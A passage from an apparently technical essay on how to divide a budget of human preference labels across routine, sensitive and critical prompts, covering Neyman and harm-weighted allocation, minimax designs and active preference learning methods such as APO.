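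Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, worked out how much to sample from each group. He split the variance into three terms, only one of which depends on how the sample is divided, and showed that this term is zero when each group's sample size (n_h) is proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation (N_h S_h). For Cochran's cities, the rule gives sample sizes of 12.2 and 11.8, which is why equal allocation did so well there.

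Labels can also cost different amounts. If a label in stratum h costs c_h, the total cost is C = Σ c_h n_h, and Cochran finds the best allocation with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

V · C = (Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h)(Σ c_h n_h) ≥ (Σ W_h S_h √c_h)²

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the allocation, so no allocation can push V · C below it. The two sides are equal only when

n_h ∝ N_h S_h / √c_h

Other things being equal, a stratum whose labels cost four times as much should get half as many. If all labels cost the same, the formula reduces to Neyman's. For the invented log, the rules give:

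| Rule | Routine | Sensitive | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 19,798 | 200 | 2 |
| Equal, until the critical prompts run out | 9,500 | 9,500 | 1,000 |
| Neyman | 19,561 | 433 | 6 |

### Six labels for the critical group

Neyman allocation raises the critical group's labels only from two to six. The number triples because the outcome varies three times as much among critical prompts as among routine ones, but it stays small because there are 9,899 routine prompts for every critical one. This allocation is suited to estimating the overall average, which critical prompts barely affect. But if the model fails on 10% of critical prompts, there is a 53% chance that six labels will show no failures.

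The simplest remedy is to set a minimum number of labels for each stratum. Cochran notes that a designer needs at least two labels per stratum to calculate a standard error, but a useful minimum depends on the precision required. To estimate a failure rate near 10% to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, a developer needs 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.03² = 384 labels from a very large stratum. The critical stratum has only 1,000 prompts, which reduces the number to 384 / (1 + 384/1,000), or about 278.

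Reserving 278 labels for critical prompts and dividing the rest by Neyman's rule leaves 19,295 for routine prompts and 427 for sensitive ones. This raises the variance of the overall average by only 1.3%. Such a small increase is typical because variance changes slowly near its minimum. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, published by Statistics Canada, proves that such a flat region exists for compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation. When many strata have precision requirements, *A Problem in Optimum Allocation* gives an iterative procedure that meets them all while minimising the overall variance at a given cost.

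### Weighting failures by harm

A minimum count protects the critical group but still treats a sensitive failure as no worse than a routine one. Harm weights change that. Let L_h be the harm from one failure in stratum h, relative to a routine failure. If the aim is to estimate total harm instead of the number of failures, every outcome in the stratum is multiplied by L_h, and so is its standard deviation. The best allocation becomes

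n_h ∝ L_h N_h S_h / √c_h

With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 and equal costs, the formula gives 3,196 routine labels, 7,071 sensitive ones and 9,733 critical ones. Only 1,000 critical prompts exist, so the developer labels all of them and splits the other 19,000 labels by the same rule, into 5,914 routine and 13,086 sensitive. The estimate of the ordinary average becomes slightly less precise, with its standard error rising from 0.07 to 0.13 percentage points for a true failure rate of 1.04%.

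Nobody can measure such weights precisely, so it is worth checking what happens if one of them is wrong by a factor of ten:

| Harm weights (routine : sensitive : critical) | Routine | Sensitive | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 100 : 10,000 | 5,914 | 13,086 | 1,000 |
| 1 : 100 : 1,000 | 5,914 | 13,086 | 1,000 |
| 1 : 100 : 100,000 | 5,914 | 13,086 | 1,000 |
| 1 : 10 : 10,000 | 15,557 | 3,443 | 1,000 |
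| 1 : 1,000 : 10,000 | 822 | 18,178 | 1,000 |
| 1 : 2 : 3 | 19,136 | 847 | 17 |

The critical weight can be wrong tenfold in either direction without changing the allocation, because the developer should label every critical prompt as long as the weight is above about 555. The sensitive weight matters much more, because the sensitive group has more prompts than the developer would label. If the true sensitive weight is 100 and the developer uses 10 or 1,000, the variance of the harm estimate nearly triples. This is still far less than under proportional allocation, which would make the variance more than 9,000 times as large as the best design does.

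The weights in the last row of the table are closer to those researchers have used. *HALF* (2025), a framework for testing the fairness of language models, gives severe, moderate and mild uses weights of 3, 2 and 1. Weights in that range are fine for averaging scores across a few categories of similar size, but they can't make up for one group being 9,899 times smaller than another. A developer who used them for sampling would label 17 critical prompts.

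Steeper weights also affect some conclusions more than others. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) measures the share of medical image questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate below a limit. Changing the weights for low, moderate and high harm from 1, 1, 1 to 1, 3, 9 hardly altered the ranking of methods on any dataset, but on one dataset it roughly halved the share of questions each method could answer. A developer who only needs to know which of two models is safer can probably tolerate rougher weights than one who has to report a total.

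When the aim is to find failures, following up those already found may matter more than harm weights. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline tasks, weighted from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an irreversible action). Dividing a budget of 50 trials evenly found 25% of the harm-weighted failures that a perfect rule would have found. Favouring tasks that had already failed raised this to 67%, and also multiplying by the harm weight raised it to 82%. The full method, which also predicted failures from features of each task, reached 86%. But 46 of the 70 tasks failed at least once, so early trials quickly showed which tasks to repeat. Fifty trials on critical prompts with a 1% failure rate would often find no failures to follow up.

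### Estimating the spread before labelling

All of these formulas need S_h, which the developer doesn't know before labelling. Neyman warned that adjusting the allocation wrongly can give worse results than proportional sampling, and advised proportional sampling for surveys whose designers can't yet say what they will study. Even when they can, the best allocation for one outcome may be far from the best for another, according to *Stratification*, a chapter on survey methods. For example, harmful advice may vary most in one stratum and flattery in another.

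A pilot sample is the usual solution, but a small one can mislead. If annotators label ten critical prompts and the failure rate is 10%, they have a 35% chance of seeing no failures. The estimated S is then zero, and Neyman's rule gives the stratum no more labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which describes a method for auditing model outputs, uses a pilot of ten per stratum and avoids an estimate of zero by adding half a failure to the failure count and one to the sample size. Ten successes then give an estimated failure rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and an S of 0.21. *TS-Neyman* (2026) keeps updating its estimates of S as labels arrive, so an unlucky early sample matters less.

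Predictions from another model can replace the pilot. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has a smaller model answer each prompt ten times and uses its uncertainty to estimate the spread. This works only if outcomes vary on the same prompts that make the smaller model uncertain. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports a case where a similar approach failed. People approved of only 77% of the answers in the stratum with the highest automatic scores, so outcomes there varied a lot, but the rule gave that stratum too few labels.

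Confident predictions are especially risky when a mistake would be large. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, study how to decide whether a new version of a model is more accurate than the old one, using an AI judge and as few human labels as possible. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a prompt correctly. Neyman allocation would rarely have a person check that prompt, though the judge could be completely wrong about it. In their tests, Neyman allocation used more labels with a judge that was 99.9% accurate than with one that was 93.3% accurate. Their design gives each prompt a minimum chance of selection, proportional to how far the true outcome could fall below the prediction. A designer could apply the same idea to harm rather than accuracy, giving a prompt a higher minimum chance if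 an unexpected failure on it would be worse.

### Dividing labels for training

Estimating a failure rate and reducing it call for different allocations. For training, what matters is how fast errors fall as labels accumulate, and a common model is a power law: a stratum's error is a_h · n_h^(−α), where a_h measures how hard the stratum is to learn and α how quickly more labels help. The developer wants to minimise harm-weighted error,

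Σ W_h L_h a_h n_h^(−α)

for a fixed total number of labels. At the minimum, moving one label from any stratum to another must bring no gain, so α W_h L_h a_h n_h^(−α−1) is the same everywhere. Solving for n_h gives

n_h ∝ (W_h L_h a_h)^(1/(1+α))

The harm weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 almost cancel the groups' rarity, so W_h L_h is 0.99 for routine prompts and 1 for each of the other groups. If a_h is also the same for every group, each gets about a third of the budget whatever α is. But the critical group has only 1,000 prompts, or about 700 if the developer keeps 300 for testing. Once those are used, the other two groups share the rest of the budget almost evenly.

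Without harm weights, the critical group's allocation depends heavily on α. The group gets two labels at α = 0.02 and 41 at α = 0.5. The larger figure is twenty times its proportional share, even though the aim is only to reduce the average error, because the model learns more from the first few examples of a rare kind than from the ten-thousandth routine one.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, derived this rule (without harm weights) and tested the assumptions behind it. Their model lets a group also learn from other groups' data:

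error in group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total number of examples, and δ_g is the error that no amount of data removes. The middle term is a simple form of carry-over. It drops out of the allocation rule because n is fixed, so moving labels between groups doesn't change it.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to five datasets, and p varied widely. For images of animals and vehicles, p was about 0.5 and other groups' data hardly helped. For book reviews, p was 0.07 for history books and 0.02 for fantasy, and the total amount of data mattered much more. If these exponents held for critical prompts, going from 2 labels to 700 would cut the part of the error that depends on the group's own data by 95% at p = 0.5 and by 11% at p = 0.02. Starting from 2 labels extrapolates far below the fitted range, since they fitted their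 curves only to groups with at least 50 to 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset.

Data from other groups can also do harm, a possibility the model excludes. In a collection of skin-lesion images from several studies, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving them out raised accuracy on the other studies, measured by the area under the ROC curve, from 0.890 to 0.905. Similarly, thousands of harmless medical questions might teach a model to treat an overdose message as harmless too.

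Later work casts doubt on the power law itself. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They used three image datasets and one dataset of online comments, which a language model classified as toxic or not. The model did equally well on some groups whether it trained only on them or without them. Groups that were scarce in pretraining, or on which the model did badly at first, didn't reliably benefit from more data. Power-law fits changed a lot with small changes in the data.

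The difference between the pretrained model's internal representations of the groups did predict the benefit. If the model represented two groups almost identically, training on one also worked for the other. A developer could measure this difference between critical and routine prompts before buying any labels. But Alloula and colleagues tested only yes-or-no classification and leave the data mixture for language models to future work, so nobody has shown that their measure works for preference data.

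Another option is to make small changes to the mix and measure their effect. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) compares two ways to do this on a set of bird images with four groups. One adds 10% more data to each group in turn and retrains the model, which takes five training runs per estimate. The other uses gradients to calculate the best direction in which to change the mix, with almost no extra computation, and it produced better average and worst-group accuracy. The best direction did not always make the groups more equal in size. For large language models, five training runs per estimate would take a lot of computation, so the gradient method looks more practical if it also works on text.

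The developer also has to decide how many labels to use for training and how many to use for measuring failures. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) considers a language model that predicts people's answers, where some human labels improve the model and the rest correct its remaining bias. If the model's error follows a power law with exponent α, the share used for training should never exceed α/(α + 1), which is a third at α = 0.5. This limit applies when the aim is an accurate estimate, so a developer who mainly wants a better-behaved model would use a larger share for training. But when α is small, training labels bring little improvement, so there is more reason to use labels to measure failures.

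### Several expert labels on one prompt

Once every critical prompt has a label, the only way to buy more information about that group from this log is to label the same prompts again. For large strata this is wasteful. Suppose B² is the variance between prompts and E² the variance that comes from annotators' disagreement. With n prompts and r labels on each, the variance of the average is

(B² + E²/r) / n = (r B² + E²) / (n r)

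For a fixed total of n r labels, this is smallest at r = 1, so it is better to label a new prompt than to relabel an old one, as long as new prompts are available.

The critical group has only 1,000 prompts, so extra labels there have to be repeat labels on the same prompts. If each expert picks the better response 75% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%. Experts with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Five labels on each critical prompt would use 5,000 of the 20,000 labels, and the harm-weighted rule would divide the rest into 4,669 for routine prompts and 10,331 for sensitive ones. Repeat labels also show where experts disagree, so the developer can avoid training on a three-to-two verdict as though it were certain.

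The high cost of expert labels can change the plan more than the harm weights do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was made, estimates that each human comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Because the formula uses the square root of cost, this sevenfold difference in price changes the allocation by a factor of only 2.6. Labels from clinicians or lawyers would cost much more. Suppose a sensitive label costs 4 times as much as a routine one, a critical label costs 25 times as much, and the budget would buy 20,000 routine labels. With the same harm weights, the developer should buy about 968 routine labels, 1,071 sensitive ones and 590 critical ones. Critical labels would then make up 22% of the labels and use 74% of the budget.

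### Objections to harm weights, and minimax designs

Some people will object that harms of different kinds can't be added together. A weight of 10,000 treats one fatal answer about drugs as equal to ten thousand dull birthday messages, and many would deny that any number of dull messages could be as bad. The weights also treat all failures within a group as equally bad, though one critical failure may lead to a death and another may cause no harm. The developer usually chooses the weights but doesn't bear most of the harm.

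Declining to choose weights doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because every allocation is the best one for some set of weights. Neyman's formula, solved for the weights, gives L_h ∝ n_h / (N_h S_h). Proportional allocation would suit someone who thinks a critical failure matters a third as much as a routine one. A plan with 19,000 routine labels, 500 sensitive and 500 critical implies weights of about 1, 1.2 and 86. Few developers would defend treating a sensitive failure as only 1.2 times as important as a routine one. Calculating the implied weights lets developers check a plan they reached by other means, though it doesn't answer the objection that harms can't be added together.

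Minimax designs make the worst group's result as good as possible, instead of minimising a weighted total. For estimation, this means giving every group's failure rate the same standard error, which takes about 3,760 routine labels, 15,270 sensitive ones and 970 critical ones. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide how much worse a death is than a dull message, but it assumes that an error of one percentage point matters equally in every group.

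For training, minimax rules can produce extreme allocations. Equalising a_h · n_h^(−α) across groups requires n_h ∝ a_h^(1/α). At α = 0.2, a group that is twice as hard to learn gets 32 times as many labels, and a group that hardly improves with data can take almost the whole budget. The allocation is also sensitive to the pilot data. Rolf and colleagues used 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres to choose a minimax allocation for a larger dataset. Averaged over ten trials, this allocation gave a lower error on the worse genre than equal or proportional allocation did, without raising the overall error. But the recommended share for one genre varied across trials from almost nothing to 4% when the new dataset had 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% when it had 40,000.

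Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, put weighted and minimax rules into a single formula. They divide human labels among people with different preferences, and an AI model labels whatever the humans don't. In slightly simplified notation, they maximise

Σ w_i u_i^ρ / ρ

where u_i measures how accurately the labels represent person i and w_i is that person's weight. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted average. As ρ becomes more negative, badly represented people count for more, and below some value the best allocation is the minimax one, whatever the weights.

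They also prove that maximising the unweighted average can leave one group's needs unmet even when the budget could meet everyone's, and that some set of weights always fixes this. A developer who dislikes harm weights could therefore set a required standard for each group of prompts and derive the weights from those standards. The proof assumes that labels for one group don't affect results for another, which is true of label accuracy but not of a model trained on the labels.

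Their experiments are a rare test of an allocation rule in preference training. They used DPO to train a language model with four billion parameters, gave extra weight to a chosen tenth of the people, and set ρ to −5. Human labels on 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on true ones. The result is encouraging for the method, but it is weak evidence about real annotators or dangerous prompts because the "people" were role-played profiles with synthetic preferences.

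### Balancing without stakes

Recent projects deliberately balance their data by skill or source. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, reports that its human-labelled preference prompts cover all general visual abilities at "a balanced scale".

*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to mark which of 15 preferences, such as accuracy, creativity and ethical compliance, each prompt in a public pool could test. It then used stratified sampling to choose 20,000 prompts with balanced coverage of the 15. The method doesn't estimate how much harm a bad response would do. Equal allocation would help high-stakes prompts if they had their own stratum, as the 1,000 critical labels in the equal design show. In *STAGE*, these prompts are scattered across strata defined by skill, so a question about a fatal dose counts towards "accuracy" the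 same way as a question about a film's release date. The trained model scored higher on average than the alternatives, but the experiments that removed parts of the method left the sampling unchanged, so they don't show whether the balance helped.

Agentic prompts make the omission more serious. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) built 30,000 preference pairs to train ToolRM, a family of reward models that judge how well other models use tools. They balanced the pairs by source dataset, of which there were seven, and by the size of the quality gap between the two responses, and they prioritized complex tasks. They measured complexity as the number of tool calls in the correct response plus the number of arguments in those calls, so a flight search with twelve fields scores 13, while a command that deletes a customer's account and takes only the account number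 scores 2.

An earlier filter may also have removed some of the most useful prompts. Li and colleagues had five models respond to each prompt and discarded it if no response was fully correct, reasoning that the prompt or its reference answer was probably faulty. That is reasonable for most of the pool, but a prompt that all five models get wrong could also be one where a deployed agent would do damage. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's scores show that a simple rule can recognise payments and irreversible actions from the task definition alone. If such a rule flagged high-stakes prompts before the filter ran, a person could check the few that every model got wrong instead of discarding them.

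## Choosing individual prompts by what a label would teach

The harm-weighted plan gives 13,086 labels to the 100,000 sensitive prompts and 5,914 to the 9,899,000 routine ones, so the developer still has to choose which prompts in each stratum to label. Random selection gives every prompt in a stratum the same chance, but some labels teach the reward model much more than others. If annotators have already compared responses to 200 questions about taking ibuprofen with food, another one will teach it almost nothing. But a cheerful story that mentions an empty pill bottle halfway through may be the only prompt in its stratum where annotators prefer a response that interrupts the story. Active learning methods use the current model to decide which examples to label next.

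### A prompt that random selection misses

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that random selection can leave a reward model badly wrong about one prompt while it is right about all the others. Their example has N prompts, each with two possible responses, a and a′, where a is always better. The reward model is linear, meaning that it scores each response with a weighted sum of two numbers that describe the response, called features. Training changes only the weights.

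Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a single vector z, the features of a minus the features of a′, describes each prompt:

- for the N − 1 ordinary prompts, z = (1, 0)
- for the one odd prompt, z = (−1/2, √3/2)
- the true weights are θ = α · (1/2, √3/2), where α sets how strongly annotators prefer a

Multiplying z by θ gives a score gap of α/2 for every prompt, so the true weights always favour a. On the odd prompt, the first feature counts against a, but the second outweighs it.

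The developer now labels T prompts chosen at random, and the proof takes four steps:

1. All T prompts are ordinary with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
2. Das and colleagues set α to 2 ln(N − 1), which makes annotators choose a with probability 1 − 1/N on any prompt. All T labels then favour a with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
3. If both things happen, the labels contain information only about the first feature. The fit limits the length of the weight vector to α, and the best fit within that limit puts everything on the first feature, giving weights of (α, 0).
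4. On the odd prompt, these weights give a score gap of −α/2, so the reward model prefers a′.

Steps 1 and 2 both happen with probability (1 − 1/N)^(2T), which is at least 1 − 2T/N. With a million prompts and 20,000 labels, the reward model therefore has at least a 96% chance of ranking the odd prompt's responses wrongly. Annotators would choose response a 99.9999% of the time, but the model gives that same probability to a′. One correct label on the odd prompt would have reversed the ranking.

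Das and colleagues judge a model by its worst prompt, the one with the largest loss of reward in the pool. The same model is right on 999,999 prompts out of a million, so an ordinary evaluation, which averages over prompts, would not detect the error. The worst prompt is the better measure when a single response could kill someone, but the proof shows only that such errors are possible and doesn't estimate how common they are. It also assumes fixed features, whereas a real reward model adjusts its features during training and may have learned in pretraining what an empty pill bottle implies. It matters less that the annotators are nearly unanimous, because with noisier labels the usual penalty on large weights would still set the second weight to zero.

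### Choosing the most uncertain comparison

The remedy that Das and colleagues propose, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses the prompt and pair of responses whose score gap the labels so far leave most uncertain. It keeps track of what the labels have covered in an information matrix,

H = λI + Σ σ′(z · θ̂) z zᵀ, summed over the labelled pairs

where θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights, σ′ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve and λ is a small positive constant. If φ(x, a) stands for the features of response a to prompt x, the uncertainty of a comparison is

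b = ‖φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′)‖, measured under H⁻¹, which equals √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The algorithm computes b for every available comparison, asks an annotator about the one with the largest b, refits the weights, updates H and repeats.

The practical version of APO drops the σ′ factor, and λ can be 1 for simplicity. In the example, after 100 ordinary labels, b is √(1/101), or 0.10, for another ordinary prompt and √(0.25/101 + 0.75), or 0.87, for the odd one. APO would choose the odd prompt well before then, by its second label.

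Das and colleagues prove an upper bound on APO's worst-prompt loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of labels. Four times as many labels therefore halve the bound. The bound also grows with the number of features and with √κ, where κ is large if annotators nearly all agree. In their example κ is at least a million, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful at 20,000 labels, even though the algorithm needs only two labels.

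They also tested APO in two experiments. The first used a sentiment classifier instead of annotators to label the more positive of two film-review texts as preferred. A reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The second used single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF. In both experiments, policies trained with APO's reward model beat those trained with random selection 60% to 40%.

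The HH-RLHF result probably overstates the benefit. Das and colleagues built a training pool in which another reward model scored 56% of the pairs as near-ties, up from about 43% in the source data. They did this because random selection would do badly in such a pool. They then used the same reward model to decide which policy won. Both experiments report averages, so neither tests the claim about the worst prompt.

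In the HH-RLHF experiment, accuracy was also higher when the same number of labels was collected in 20 small batches rather than 5 large ones. APO scores every comparison at the start of a batch, so near-copies of one unusual prompt all score highly and can fill the batch. The practical version's matrix depends only on features, so a developer can avoid this by updating the matrix after each choice, without waiting for the annotator.

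### Optimal experimental design

APO adapts a much older idea. Statisticians who plan experiments choose measurements that will pin down a model's unknown weights as tightly as possible, and they can often do so before taking any measurements. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply this to preference labels. They give prompt i a share π_i of the labels and choose the shares that maximise

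log det Σ π_i A_i A_iᵀ

where the columns of A_i are the feature differences between the responses to prompt i. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960, which Mukherjee and colleagues extend to prompts with more than two responses, shows that the same shares also minimise the largest prediction variance on any prompt. Since the shares don't depend on the labels, a developer can compute them once and send all the prompts to annotators together.

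In Das and colleagues' example, this design gives the odd prompt 10,000 of the 20,000 labels. That would be right for the worst-prompt measure if the noise in each label were independent, as Mukherjee and colleagues assume. But if real annotators labelled one overdose message 10,000 times, they would mostly repeat each other's judgement, including any mistake they share.

The guarantee is also weak for models of realistic size. The bound on the squared error is proportional to d²/n for d features and n labels. With 2,000 features and 20,000 labels, d²/n is 200, which corresponds to an error of about 14 in a score gap, while a gap of 3 already means that 95% of annotators agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, notes that such designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

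### When a wide margin of error doesn't matter

APO and optimal design both look at how wide the margin of error is and ignore where it lies. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels on preferences the model has already settled. If the score gap lies somewhere between 2 and 6, the margin is wide, but a is the better response anywhere within it. If the gap lies between −0.3 and 0.5, another label could change the ranking. Their algorithm therefore chooses the comparison with the largest value of

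half the width of the interval − |estimated score gap|

which is −2 for the wide interval and 0.3 for the narrow one.

Zhao and Jun's method can need far fewer labels than a method that chooses comparisons by width alone. Suppose each of 100 comparisons depends on its own feature, 99 have a score gap of 1 and the last has a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width-only method needs about 100/0.1², or 10,000 labels, to rank every pair correctly, while Zhao and Jun's needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. On HH-RLHF, their method predicted preferences better than random selection, APO and an optimal-design method, averaged over 50 runs. As in APO's theory, the test kept the language model fixed and trained only the final weights.

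But about half of those 200 labels go to the one near-tied pair, where choosing the wrong response loses only a tenth as much reward as a mistake on any other pair. Zhao and Jun criticise the worst-prompt measure because it ignores small differences between responses. For critical prompts this is reasonable, because a developer needs the model to tell a safe answer about an overdose from a fatal one, and it matters much less which of two safe answers the model prefers.

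### Small gaps or large gaps

Two recent methods use the predicted gap in opposite ways. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, on the grounds that a pair the model already separates easily produces little change in training. To calculate the gap, they measure how much more likely an aligned model makes each response than the same model did before preference training. They then subtract the figure for the rejected response from the figure for the preferred one.

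The results for reward models, as percentages correct on the benchmark RewardBench, are:

| Dataset | Safety: smallest gaps | Safety: random 10% | Safety: all data | Overall: smallest gaps | Overall: random 10% | Overall: all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.6 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
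| RLHFlow | 82.2 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

On all four datasets, training on the tenth of the data that the method selected gave better results on safety questions than training on all of it. But on Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% with all the data to 61.4% with the selected tenth.

This method saves training time but not labels, because it sorts pairs that are already labelled. It also uses the sign of the gap, so it first keeps pairs where the selecting model prefers the response that the label rejects. Some of these are mistakes by the model, which are very useful, and others are labelling errors. Before labelling, a developer can only look for gaps near zero, and the table doesn't show whether that would work.

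In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead recommend comparing responses with a large predicted difference in quality. They keep every prompt, generate responses from 30 models and choose which two an AI judge should compare. Choosing the most uncertain pair raised the trained policy's average benchmark score by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Two new methods that favour a large predicted difference raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen with these methods did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models trained on the most uncertain pairs did about as well as those trained on random pairs.

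These findings may fit together, though neither team tested this explanation. In UltraFeedback, the preferred response is the highest-scoring of four and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. Some pairs therefore differ a lot in quality, and when the model predicts a small gap for one of those, it has underestimated a real difference. In the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, methods that favoured good responses often paired two strong ones, which left a judge little difference to label. The most useful comparison would then have a large real gap that the model underestimates, as with the pill bottle in the story.

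### Comparisons with random selection

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Their method chooses the prompts on which the policy's responses are most unpredictable, then the response pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with a version of DPO that collects new labels as the policy changes. AI judges supplied the labels.

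Active selection brought no consistent benefit. On the harmlessness prompts, with GPT-5-mini as judge, randomly chosen pairs gave a higher win rate against the starting model for all three policies tested. The largest gap was 85% to 66%. Each round of active selection also took 181 seconds instead of 9. That extra computing isn't worthwhile when the labels come from a cheap AI judge, but it costs little compared with a clinician's time.

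Active selection did help where training was unstable. One small model trained with random selection and a safety-specific judge lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks, and its three runs varied hugely. The model lost nothing when active selection was used instead. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so their result doesn't rule out others.

It also doesn't contradict the proof of Das and colleagues. A win rate is an average, so it would barely change if a method corrected the model's response to the worst prompt in a million. In the studies described here, actively selecting prompts brought uneven average gains. The studies didn't measure its effect on rare, dangerous prompts, which are the main reason to consider active selection.

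### Where uncertainty scores fail

Every uncertainty score depends on how the model represents the responses. If the features make the odd prompt look like an ordinary one, its z also becomes (1, 0), its uncertainty falls to 0.10 like that of the other prompts, and APO no longer ranks it above them. Similarly, a label on one painkiller question can make another with a different dose look redundant. The critical turns that a classifier misses are probably also the ones a reward model represents poorly.

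APO can skip a valuable prompt when both responses contain the same mistake. If the current model overlooks the pill bottle in both of its responses, their features will be nearly the same and b will be close to zero, even though the model badly needs correcting on that prompt. Taking responses from several models, as Melikidze and colleagues do, makes this less likely. It also adds to the computation, since scoring the whole invented log would take at least 20 million responses to choose 20,000 comparisons.

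A reward model can be confident and wrong, and a method that chooses prompts by uncertainty will rarely select these mistakes. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals around the two responses' scores don't overlap, and it penalises confident mistakes when ranking the methods. The size and initial training of the underlying model affected the quality of the estimates most. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that instead chooses pairs on which the model confidently prefers one response. This method found many confident errors, and training on them improved the policy. For critical prompts, a developer should have people check some of the confident predictions as well as the uncertain ones.

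More labels can't remove all uncertainty. If annotators split evenly over which of two poems is better, the estimated gap stays near zero however many of them vote. A method that looks for small gaps will keep choosing such pairs, and Zhao and Jun's proof has to assume that no exact ties exist. APO eventually chooses other pairs because the margin of error shrinks with repeated labels. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes a gradient-based method, predicts that different active methods will perform about the same on very noisy datasets. It also found that gradients favour pairs with long responses unless the developer corrects for length, which is another way a pair can score high for reasons unrelated to what its label would teach.

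Uncertainty also doesn't measure harm. The most uncertain prompts in a whole log might be garbled text, invented languages or elaborate role-play, with few emergencies among them. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that, in reinforcement learning generally, reducing uncertainty in different places can have very different effects on the final policy, and the most uncertain places may be far from anything a good policy would do.

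Multiplying b by a harm weight mostly recreates the strata. If sensitive prompts have a weight of 100 and critical prompts have a weight of 10,000, a critical prompt outranks a sensitive one until its uncertainty is a hundred times smaller. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of labels, so that takes about 10,000 times as many labels. The developer would label nearly every critical prompt first, as they already would under the harm-weighted budget.

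### Combining scores with strata and a random share

It is simpler to use harm to set the budget for each stratum and use uncertainty only within it. The developer can then choose part of each stratum's sample at random and the rest by score. If a stratum has N_h prompts and prompt i has score s_i, the chance of choosing it on any one draw is

ε / N_h + (1 − ε) · s_i / Σ s

where ε is the random share and the sum covers the stratum. With ε at one half, every sensitive prompt has at least about a 6% chance of entering the sample, compared with about 13% under purely random selection. Always taking the highest scores would leave most prompts with no chance at all, and no weighting could correct for that afterwards.

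Choosing a share of the prompts at random does little harm if the scores are good. In the example of Das and colleagues, a developer who gave APO only half the labels would still find the odd prompt almost immediately. If the scores are useless, the randomly chosen half of the sample is still sound. The developer can add variety to the half chosen by score by grouping prompts with similar features and limiting how many come from each group, after checking that the groups don't mix prompts that need opposite answers.

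Another option is to choose all the prompts at random within each stratum and use scores only to decide which responses to compare. This option has better support, since the largest gains in the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues came from choosing responses. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, also let prompts arrive at random, then drew the pair of models to compare with probabilities that depended on uncertainty. They found the best model for each prompt with fewer comparisons than uniform selection. They were routing prompts to models, not training one, but using the same design to collect training data would keep every prompt's inclusion probability known.

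Selection matters less for the critical group. If the budget covers all 1,000 prompts, the developer doesn't need to choose among them. If expert fees limit the plan to 590, the developer should set aside about 300 at random as a test set before computing any scores, then choose the other 290 for training. For the larger strata, the developer can use the random share to check whether the scores help, by training one reward model on the random prompts and another on an equal number of high-scoring ones. The developer can then compare the two models on held-out prompts from each stratum separately, so that the routine majority doesn't hide a difference on the critical prompts.

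## Reaching situations too rare to appear in the logs

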